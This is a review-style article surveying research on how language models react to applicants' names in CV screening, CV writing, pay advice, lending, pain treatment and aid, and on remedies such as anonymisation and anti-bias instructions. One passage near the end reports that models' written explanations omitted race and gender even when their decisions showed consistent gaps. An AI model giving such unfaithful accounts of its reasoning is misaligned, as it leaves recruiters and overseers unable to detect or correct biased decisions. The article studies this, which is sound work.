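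This result arises partly because the judges saw the name on the CV but almost never in the summary, so they had little opportunity to favour a group directly when scoring summaries. The increase in flips comes mainly from showing the judges a single sentence of opinion, which few recruiters would rely on. With the whole summary, flips were less common than with the CV for one judge and more common for the other. Instability did carry over to the scores in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most in how much initiative it described. In those cases, GPT-4o-mini's scores differed by two points or more 15.2% of the time with whole summaries, against 7.2% with full CVs. The flip rates include the noise floor, so they overstate the effect of names alone.

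### Whether recruiters correct the model

Employers often present human review as a safeguard against biased software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed who was paying attention. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men from one racial group and one from the other.

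The "AI" was a set of recommendations that the researchers had prepared in advance. Some favoured neither group, some had a moderate bias based on the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested earlier, and some recommended only one group. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | AI recommendations for White candidates (%) | Participants choosing mostly White candidates (%) |
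|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74 | 75 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26 | 25 |
| Only White candidates | 100 | 90 |
| No White candidates | 0 | 9 |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted an extreme one only a little. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. When the AI recommended no White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates than without AI. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

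The experiment made it easy to agree with the AI because the four serious candidates were equally good. Participants could follow its advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and they had little else to guide a choice they could not split evenly. Recruiters comparing unequal candidates might disagree with the AI more often. The CVs mentioned racial and ethnic associations as well as names, so the experiment measures how people respond to biased advice, not how they respond to a name. The results give little reason to expect a human reader to notice a small bias, but they also do not show that reviewers make such a bias larger.

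Evidence from a working recruitment service is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled over 27 months. A model recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could check the list before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. The search results hid candidates' names, photographs and genders.

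If Jobindex had simply contacted the model's top choices, women's selection-rate ratio would have been 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the recommendations and 0.85 for those who checked them first. The last group offers the best comparison because its choices can be compared with the model's top choices for the same vacancies, which had a ratio of 0.71. These recruiters partly corrected the imbalance when choosing from the list, where the ratio rose to 0.79, and corrected it further in their own searches afterwards, where it reached 0.88.

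Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Kaya and Bogers also calculated the ratios from all the CVs in the database, not just those of people qualified for each job, so the ratios partly reflect the different occupations of men and women. Recruiters could not see names, so their corrections don't show that people notice a name effect. The researchers suspect that the model learned some of its preference for men from earlier years, when recruiters still saw names and photographs. If so, a name effect from those years could persist in the recommendations long after names were hidden from recruiters.

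Unlike the participants in the online experiment, the Danish recruiters could look beyond the model's suggestions. That may be why they did better, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A more accurate model might make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they received higher-quality AI advice.

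### When many employers use the same model

Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants because of how it reacts to their names. If ten employers use separate models with unrelated errors, a qualified applicant to all ten will average half a wrongful rejection, and almost nobody will be wrongly rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model in the same way, the average is still half a rejection, but one applicant in twenty is wrongly rejected by all ten and the rest by none. Symmetric instability is therefore more serious when employers share a model, because applicants send the same name with every application.

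Researchers call the use of one system by many decision-makers an algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that choose between one vendor's ranking and their own independent judgement. They showed that firms can end up with weaker hires when they all use the ranking, even though it is more accurate for any one firm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that the same applicants are more likely to be rejected repeatedly when different systems share even one component. Competing vendors may share such a component by building their products on the same language model.

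*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes part of the worry about firms sharing a model. If firms hire one after another from a shared ranking, each takes the highest-ranked candidate left, so someone the first firm passes over may still get the next job. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, sharing a model changes who ends up without work but not how many people do. Many different models could also reject a group everywhere for different reasons, although a bias in one shared model is more likely than the same bias in all of them.

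That reply works better for job offers than for screening, because two firms can interview the same person even though only one can employ them full-time. As *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out, if every firm interviews the top scorers from one model, each applicant gets the same answer from all of them. When someone accepts a job, an applicant just below the threshold still doesn't get an interview unless a firm goes back to its list.

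In practice, employers use different instructions, advertisements and thresholds, and a language model may give a different answer on another run, so identical rejections are less likely. Nobody has measured how often an applicant faces the same name effect at different employers. The closest evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who found that applicants screened by one vendor's game-based tests were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than chance would predict. Those tests did not use names.

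## Other employment uses, and credit, health care and aid

Beyond CV screening, people ask language models to write CVs, suggest jobs and advise on pay. A model often has to fill in details that the user left out, so a name can affect what it makes up about a person as well as how it rates them. Outside employment, the same models can read loan applications, medical notes and requests for aid.

### CVs written for a name

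Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, had GPT-3.5 write CVs from names alone. The CVs for women's names showed less work experience than those for men's names, and the CVs for Asian and Hispanic names included signs of an immigrant background.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports that when ChatGPT wrote CVs for male and female names, it made the women younger and less experienced, although American census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. When it evaluated CVs, it rated older men more highly. In an account of the study from Stanford University (2025), Guilbeault suggests that the model interprets each job through stereotypes. For a construction job, it might emphasise the ability to fix things, which people associate with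 men. This explanation is a conjecture, since AI companies reveal little about how they train their models.

A real job seeker normally supplies the dates and employers, so the model has less to invent. It could still emphasise different details depending on the person's name.

Researchers at Bocconi University studied AI CV writing and screening together in *Automating inequality?* (*PNAS*, November 2026). They had six models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), a classifier could still identify the intended gender from the wording 81% of the time after the researchers removed direct references to it.

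The design separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the applicant's stated gender. Suppose a model writes one CV for Emily and one for Greg. Emily's CV scores 80 under her name and 81 under Greg's. Greg's CV scores 82 under Emily's name and 83 under his own. Greg's wording adds two points and his name adds one, so he finishes three points ahead when each applicant uses their own CV. A name-swap test on either CV would detect only the one-point effect of the name.

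The gap in screening scores between men and women averaged close to zero across all 98 occupations. But both tended to be at a disadvantage in occupations where most workers are of the other sex. The AI researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré, commenting in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), puts the gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. In those where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

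The average gender gap across occupations doesn't show which applicants a model puts at a disadvantage. Suppose 90 men and 10 women apply for one job, 10 men and 90 women apply for another, and the model deducts the same number of points from each applicant whose gender is in the minority. The average gap across the two jobs is zero, but the 20 people who lose points are all trying to enter a field where their own gender is rare. A model biased in this way would help keep occupations segregated.

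This only partly fits Rozado's experiment, in which models preferred women in nearly all the male-dominated professions too, perhaps because they had to choose between two CVs. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) switched the name and gender on Mexican CVs and, much like the Bocconi researchers, found gaps in opposite directions in different occupations.

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, a December 2024 talk on an earlier version of the Bocconi work, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminated against women. The bias, already strongest in male-dominated occupations, grew when models both wrote and screened the CVs. The later version found almost no average gap, which is a reason not to quote the earlier result as a general finding.

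The Bocconi study also does not test names alone. Before the experiment, Elass (2024) registered a plan to tell the model that the job seeker was a woman, tell it that he was a man, or not state the gender. Bot Mutiny reports that names and explicit statements of gender did not always produce the same pattern, so the occupational gaps may differ when a name is the only cue.

Reference letters raise a similar problem, since the person described may never see the letter. Elass cites a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, which found heavy bias in letters written by language models.

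### Job suggestions and the age of a name

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, used first names to suggest age, which the CV-screening experiments did not do. They tested job recommendations from six models, using 117 American names and 30 occupations. The models favoured older-sounding names for senior roles and linked younger-sounding ones to jobs that mostly employ young people.

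The recommendations followed the age people associate with a name, not the real ages of people who have it. Johfre's survey showed that the two often differ. A model that had learned only birth statistics would have followed the real ages, so this result suggests that the model picked up stereotypes from its training text.

This is evidence that models associate first names with age, but not that an older applicant would lose an interview because of her name. A name matters most when the model has little other information, and a CV usually gives dates of education and employment, which indicate age far more clearly than a name like Deloris or Cayden.

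In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest occupations for 24 profiles of Italian graduates under 35. It suggested similar job titles for men and women, but the adjectives it used for the candidates followed gender stereotypes. With 24 profiles, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the titles.

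### Advice on pay

A chatbot can learn a user's name from a signature or an uploaded CV, and some chatbots store it for later conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study of earlier ChatGPT models, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI found no overall difference in answer quality between users with different names. Names sometimes changed an answer, but fewer than 1% of those changes reflected a harmful stereotype.

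Pay is a harder case because the model has to produce a number and the right number is uncertain. Models can favour women when hiring and men when setting pay. Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, ran more than 750,000 prompts with 320 first names through GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The models preferred White women's names when choosing a candidate, but when setting salaries one person at a time, they gave women less on average than equally qualified men. Gerszberg and colleagues found much the same in the older models they tested. Some recommended about 89 cents for a woman for every dollar for a man, even though the models rated women as better qualified. An employer who tested only the hiring decision would conclude that such a model favoured women.

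The gap in the Bocconi study was smaller. According to Carrasco Farré, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) studied the advice AI models give to job candidates rather than employers. They sent 80,000 requests to four models, describing candidates with the same qualifications but different first names, with pronouns to match. Each model recommended a target salary, then ranked 25 things the candidate might negotiate.

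All four models recommended higher targets for men. The difference averaged $5,820. It was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. Each model received the same number of requests, so without Claude Sonnet 4.6 the average is only about $2,450. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the consistent direction of the difference than on its average size.

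The models also set different priorities for men and women. The odds of a higher rank for remote or hybrid work were 2.32 times as high for women as for men. The odds were 2.26 times as high for parental leave and 0.61 times as high for shares in the company. The researchers had 500 American adults rate how strongly each item suggested a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more strongly an item suggested a caregiver, the less importance the models tended to give it for men relative to women (a correlation of −0.71). The models had no information about whether the candidates had children or wanted flexible hours.

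A possible defence is that the models were predicting what people want. Women may on average care more about flexibility, so advice that mentions it first could suit more of them. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has expressed no preference is still discrimination, even if the average is accurate. The defence is also more plausible for parental leave than for salary, since few people would want to ask for less money without something in return.

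It is not known how much this advice costs anyone, because the study did not test whether users follow it and used only typically White names. An employer can compare the salaries it offers to men and women, but a woman who receives a low target sees only her own answer and has no easy way to learn what target the model would have given a man.

In a related task, Khern-am-nuai (2025) found no evidence of gender discrimination when eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-R1, recommended hourly rates for 60,000 real freelancers. The recommendations did differ by up to 46% with age and by 19.5% to 130.4% with location. Real profiles contain more information than short descriptions. Born and colleagues deliberately provided little information in the first of their two experiments, and in the Bocconi study, adding details of education and experience reduced some of the differences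 in the CVs that models wrote. Missing information is therefore a plausible reason for larger name effects, but it does not fully explain them, because Gerszberg and colleagues found a pay gap with real CVs.

### How access decisions differ from hiring

In hiring, a name is usually the most direct sign of a person's group. Other files contain different information, and mistakes have different consequences.

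| Decision | Where a language model could meet the name | Other signs of group membership | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Top of the CV | Clubs, schools, dates | A lost interview |
| Credit | Application form, payslips, bank statements | Address, age | Refusal, or years of higher interest |
| Health care | Heading of the record, clinical notes | Age and sex, sometimes race | Untreated illness or harmful treatment |
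| Aid | Opening or signature of the appeal | Photographs, the person's own story | Unpaid rent or treatment |

A conventional credit score is calculated from a person's borrowing record and doesn't use the name. If a language model processes the whole application, the name could appear several times in its input. The model could also harm applicants without refusing them, for example by setting a higher interest rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 12% on a five-year loan of $20,000 would cost the borrower about $1,200, and a comparison of approval rates would not detect it.

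Medical notes normally state the patient's age and sex, so a name mainly adds information about race or ethnicity. Symmetric instability is more serious in medicine than in hiring. When a model wrongly rejects one of two equally qualified applicants, the other still gets the interview, but when it gives one patient too little pain relief and another too much, both are worse off.

### Loans, triage and the same models in hiring

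To test whether hiring results apply elsewhere, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same models job applications, loan applications and summaries of patients' symptoms. Each invented profile appeared under six full names, one for each combination of gender and racial group (White, Black or Hispanic). For a loan, the model decided whether to approve it and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. For a patient, it decided whether to escalate the case and rated its urgency from 1 to 5. Four models made 7,909 decisions.

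The researchers call these systems agents, but the models took no actions. Each decision came from a single request to one model, which was told, for example, to decide at once, to reason first, or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic.

Morla and colleagues first had to correct a mistake in their own method. An earlier draft had taken the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile and compared it with the difference between two runs of an unchanged profile. The first was about 2.4 times the second, which they had read as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart than two random numbers usually are. For scores that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

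expected range of six scores ≈ 2.53σ,

expected difference between two scores ≈ 1.13σ,

and 2.53 / 1.13 ≈ 2.25. A model that ignored names completely would therefore have produced a ratio of 2.25. The draft's 2.4 was only about 7% higher than that.

The corrected noise floor shows whether the spread is unusually wide, but not whether any group consistently does better. To check that, the researchers used a randomisation test, which shuffles the six names among the scores for each profile. If names make no difference, shuffling should fairly often produce group differences as large as the observed ones.

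The two checks gave different results in six comparisons. In two of these, both involving a model with downloadable weights, the spread was wider than the corrected floor, but no group consistently did better. In the other four, all about hiring, the groups differed consistently even though the spread was not unusually wide. White men's names scored lowest in all four hiring comparisons, by 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between repeated runs.

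The study therefore found consistent effects in hiring but not in lending or triage. The researchers calculate that half as much data would not have revealed the hiring effect, so the study might have missed equally small effects in the other two tasks. Three of the four models also came from one company. Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same three settings with other models and found no significant effect in any setting.

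There is less evidence on housing. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report by Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, covers evictions and loan approvals as well as promotions, university admissions and layoffs. It finds that gender, ethnicity and the order in which candidates appear can all influence a model's choice. Results from direct comparisons may exaggerate the bias that landlords and lenders would see, because most of them decide on applications individually and Rozado's hiring experiment found much less bias in that format.

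### Pain treatment

Models could have learned disparities in how doctors treat pain. American studies show that doctors treat pain less in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in White patients. In one study of emergency departments that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women received an opioid, a strong painkiller, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores.

Young and Matthews tested whether language models repeat this. They described patients with problems such as a broken thigh bone, a kidney stone or a migraine, and had models rate the pain and recommend treatment. Each case appeared with all eight combinations of four races and two sexes. One version stated the patient's race and sex, and another gave only a name. Developers train models to respond carefully when race is mentioned, so the researchers expected names to reveal bias that explicit labels might hide.

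The second study used 24 configurations of 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some of them tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers corrected within each model separately, which is less strict, a few differences remained significant, and these favoured Black patients.

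The result is strongest for pain ratings, where every difference was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. In 237 of 238 comparisons using cases written by clinicians, this held even with a margin of a quarter of a point. A model that rated Black patients' pain noticeably lower would have failed these tests.

For opioid decisions, however, the first study could not exclude a difference of about 20 points, almost twice the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency departments. A model could therefore have reproduced that human gap in full without the study detecting it.

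The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Some of this gap may come from differences in software and prompt format. But two hospitals could treat similar patients very differently if they bought different models. If the hospitals also served different communities, a racial disparity could follow even if neither model reacted to names.

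Other clinical audits report larger effects, though not always from names. Young and Matthews describe an earlier audit of their own in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions in five commercial models. These rates include the noise floor and do not show which gender did worse. Another audit they cite compared triage decisions with what later happened to the patients. It found that models changed patients' priority in harmful ways because of psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not because of race.

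### Charitable aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reported the reversal that Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce in hiring, lending and triage. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent and education, using 1.29 million real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide to their length and content. Pairing the appeals with every combination of four races and two genders gave 600 versions. Fourteen models rated them one at a time, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

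In the ratings, Black, Hispanic and Asian names scored slightly higher than White names, by 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In the rankings, Asian names placed 0.067 places below White names and Hispanic names 0.044 places below, while Black names showed no difference. Lukk suggests that these differences between formats explain why earlier audits contradicted one another.

The evidence for a reversal is weaker than that explanation implies. The ranking result for Hispanic names could be due to chance, so only Asian names have significant effects in opposite directions in the ratings and rankings. Both of their 95% confidence intervals come close to zero, running from 0.005 to 0.09 points in the ratings and from 0.017 to 0.116 places in the rankings. The statistical model allowed for differences between the 14 language models but not between names, and there were only ten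 Asian names. Allowing for differences between names would probably widen the intervals.

When models divided $10,000 among four people whose appeals were identical except for names associated with different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When each appeal told a different story, which disguised the comparison, equal splits fell to 2%. The average gap between White names and the others rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of an equal $2,500 share.

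Lukk suggests that models may recognise the obvious comparison as a test and respond in a socially acceptable way, but also notes that giving identical claims the same amount may be correct. The larger gap in the disguised version isn't necessarily evidence of hidden bias either. Like Guey and colleagues, Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps regardless of direction, so opposite gaps did not cancel out. Equal splits produce no gaps, but varied stories can produce them even without bias, so the $121 combines any bias with ordinary variation in how the models reacted to the stories.

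The stated cause of a claimant's need affected the amount they received much more than their name did. Claimants who blamed an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had led to the problem. Claimants whose own choices were the cause received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking. Mentioning treatment or another attempt to put things right added $795. These effects appeared in all three formats and across models, and they resemble the way people in Western countries judge who deserves welfare.

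A name-swap test gives every group the same causes of need, so it cannot show how judgements about those causes affect real applicants. If people in one group had to disclose addiction or a dismissal more often, they would receive less money even from a model whose decisions were unaffected by names.

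## Removing the name, instructing the model and editing the model

An employer whose screening model reacts to names can delete the names, tell the model to ignore them, or edit the model's activations to carry less information about the applicant's group. Public bodies and companies tried deleting names from applications to human recruiters years before language models could read CVs. In some of those trials, women or minorities did worse once recruiters could no longer see who they were.

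### Anonymous applications with human recruiters

Between October 2004 and June 2006, two districts of the Swedish city of Gothenburg hid applicants' names, gender and origin from the managers who chose whom to interview. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) compared these districts with a third that kept its normal procedure, using data on 3,529 applicants for 109 posts. Anonymity improved the chances of an interview for women and people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but non-Western applicants did not. One explanation is that interviewers could see who the applicants were. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* warns that hiding names may only postpone discrimination until the interview.

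A later pilot in Helsinki had more encouraging results. In 2020 the city made anonymity compulsory for 13 job titles, and managers chose interviewees from summaries without names, addresses, ages, language skills or schools. Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, compared the change in these jobs with the change in the city's other jobs. Overall, 4% of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview, against 8% of those with Finnish names. The researchers estimated that anonymity raised foreign-named applicants' chances of an interview by about 5 percentage points relative to applicants with Finnish names, enough to close the gap, and that the effect on hiring was at least as large. They found no clear effect on the balance between men and women, and no sign that the people hired earned less or left sooner.

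The hiring estimate should be read with caution. The pilot jobs attracted 2,773 applicants and led to 62 recorded hires, a rate of about 2%, so an effect of 5 percentage points looks very large. Records of who got the job were also missing more often for the pilot jobs than for the others. The city had planned to choose the anonymous vacancies at random but gave up on this. The researchers could confirm that only 44 of the 99 hiring processes were in fact anonymous, probably in part because HR staff had to remove the information by hand.

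A randomised experiment in France had the opposite result. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*) worked with the French public employment service, which sent some firms anonymous CVs and others ordinary ones. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* summarises the results. The interview rate of minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates with ordinary CVs and 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

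The firms had volunteered, which probably explains much of this. About 62% of those invited agreed to take part, and they were already more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that declined. They also gave less weight to an interrupted work history when the candidate belonged to a minority. When CVs were anonymous, recruiters could still see the interruption but not the reason for making that allowance.

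Helsinki's compulsory pilot avoided this kind of selection. When the city later let managers choose, those who opted for anonymity were younger and more often male and Finnish-speaking than the rest. Kanninen and colleagues could not tell whether they were also more or less likely to discriminate.

Australian officials showed a similar preference for women and minorities. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. One group saw numbered CVs without names. The other two saw the same CVs with names, and the researchers reversed each candidate's gender between these two groups, so Gary Richards in one was Wendy Richards in the other.

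A woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than the same CV without a name, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. Minority women were 8.6% more likely to be shortlisted when their identity was visible, and minority men were 5.8% more likely. The largest effect, 22.2%, was for an Indigenous woman, and hers was the only statistically significant effect among the individual minority candidates. The officials knew they were in a study and that no job was at stake, so they may have been more generous than usual. Excluding the few who seemed to have guessed the study's purpose did not change the results.

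Together, these trials suggest that anonymity removes whatever preference the recruiters had, so it helps groups they would have marked down and hurts groups they would have favoured.

By the same reasoning, deleting names from a language model's inputs would probably have a smaller effect than many employers might expect. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured Black-coded and female names, so deleting names would, if anything, slightly lower the selection rates of Black and female applicants. An employer might still want to delete them, because doing so also stops symmetric instability. Once the names and everything that repeats them are removed, two otherwise identical CVs become the same document, and their results can differ only because of the model's own randomness.

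### What a nameless CV still reveals

Removing the name and similar fields from an application can leave other details that suggest the applicant's group. Group information that someone can still recover from those details is called leakage.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 100 artificial CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore. The researchers made 40 versions of each CV by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, classical Indian dance, volunteering at a mosque, or building computers.

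The researchers then asked models to identify each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and from 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. An F1 score combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and a score of 1 is perfect. People did about as well when shown the same information.

The clues to ethnicity and gender came from different entries. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the list of languages alone, but that list gave it no information about gender. Identifying gender took several entries together. Adding activities raised the gender score from 0.47 to 0.77, adding volunteering raised it to 0.86, and adding hobbies raised it to 0.98.

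An employer could respond by deleting the languages too. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their experiment does not show whether the other entries would reveal ethnicity without them. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this with 620 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. They added text about community work and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, using explicit, moderate or faint cues.

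Nine open models identified the intended background in about 76% of cases, although they could also answer that they could not tell. That average depends on the mix of cues. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, so the average for the other two cue levels was about 64%. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. The models still tended to name a group instead of declining to answer, so some must often have been wrong. A wrong guess about an applicant's background could affect a decision as easily as a correct one.

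In both studies, the researchers planted the clues themselves, and many real CVs contain nothing so distinctive. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied clues that language models added unprompted. They paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, half German and half Turkish, half male and half female. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several sizes of Qwen 3 wrote a CV for every combination.

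The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered words. German job titles often show gender, so they changed *Beraterin* (female consultant) to *Berater*, and replaced both *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) with a combined form. They trained a simple classifier to predict the original name's gender from the remaining words. On CVs from profiles it had not seen, the classifier was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

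Much of the gender signal came from *Fachkraft*, a formally neutral word that also means specialist. The models tended to use it for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered word, and Gemini used *Profi*, or professional. The classifier was far less able to detect ethnicity. Its accuracy was between 50% and 52% for these three models and 56.6% for the largest Qwen model.

In this case, the name had already shaped the text before anyone removed the name. An applicant can avoid the problem by leaving out their name when asking a model to write the CV. A company that uses a model to summarise CVs could likewise delete the names before that step.

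### Recoverable information and information that changes a decision

A screening model might not use an applicant's group even when the group can be recovered from the CV. Leininger and colleagues describe this leakage as a prerequisite for bias, not as evidence of it.

Chen and Xiao tested whether models used an applicant's minority background, as well as whether they could recover it, and found very little use. When models scored each CV out of 100 against a job description, any effect of minority background that the models had in common was smaller than 0.13 points. Most of the models recommended every applicant for the shortlist, so shortlisting could hardly show a difference. All the CVs met every mandatory requirement and most of the desirable ones, so a test with borderline applicants would have been more demanding.

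Tan and colleagues did find differences in outcomes when they had 18 models score the CVs. On average, a group's versions reached the highest score given to any version for the same job about 30% of the time, with a gap of roughly six percentage points between the best-placed and worst-placed groups. In a second test, models compared each version with the original CV, which lacked the added section, and the gap in win rates was again about six points. Chinese men usually ranked first, while Indian and Malay applicants ranked lowest. The models largely agreed on this order.

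Some of the added entries may have seemed relevant to the job, since a robotics club could reasonably count in favour of an engineer. But the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When the researchers varied only the listed languages, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested. That is better evidence of a response to ethnicity, although Mandarin might look useful to an employer in a mostly Chinese country even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

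The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Suppose that 6 in every 100 CVs from one group lose one point and fall just below the top score. The group's average falls by only 0.06 points out of 100, well within the limit that Chen and Xiao found, but its share of top scores falls by six percentage points. This would affect who gets an interview if an employer interviews only the top scorers, but not if it interviews everyone above 70. Chen and Xiao also calculated top scores, but with only 20 basic CVs their margins of error were too wide to settle the matter, and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

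Their comparison of pairs shows that a test can exaggerate leakage by forcing a choice. When models had to choose between a minority applicant's CV and an Anglo applicant's, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, far below the regulators' warning level of 0.8. If every comparison has a winner, a ratio of 0.39 means minority applicants won about 28% of the time. When the researchers allowed ties, the disparity disappeared. In comparisons of CVs with and without the added section, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

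Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever CV came first, and they chose a CV with a neutral extra section over one with any of the five backgrounds, including Anglo. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the models prefer one ethnicity over another. It could still matter if an employer's ranking software cannot declare a tie.

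### Telling the model to ignore race and gender

An instruction is easy to add and can be used with any model. Early studies also suggested that it was enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held when the prompt was more like one an employer would write.

One study used 111 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from Google and Mistral.

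With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the three commercial models selected Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the conditions, average gaps reached 12 points, and with particular instructions they reached 15.

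Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. No single element of the prompt predicted the result. An employer who tested one version of a prompt and then added a sentence about selectivity could introduce a gap that was absent from the test.

Every gap favoured Black over White applicants or women over men. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page was one possible cause, but the gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted it. The anti-bias instruction might also have led the models to favour these groups. The main comparisons all included such an instruction, so they show that it failed to prevent the gaps but not whether it made them smaller or larger.

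**The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias.** The researchers searched the explanations for references to race or gender, and also had GPT-4o read them. Neither method found any, even in conditions with a clear gap. The researchers then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which had received special training in reasoning, in a condition where it chose Black and female applicants for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name for 63 CVs, and none of the accompanying reasoning mentioned race or gender. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, but a recruiter who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect even a consistent gap of 10 points.

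Asking a model for reasons does not reliably make its decisions fairer either. When Tan and colleagues had models explain their decisions in two or three sentences, the average gap between groups rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in scoring. Some models improved and others got worse, and the overall change could have been due to chance.

Instructions were also unreliable in other studies. A reminder of anti-discrimination rules did not remove the preferences that Gaebler and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts and CVs in the standard Japanese format. All five favoured women, and still did when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

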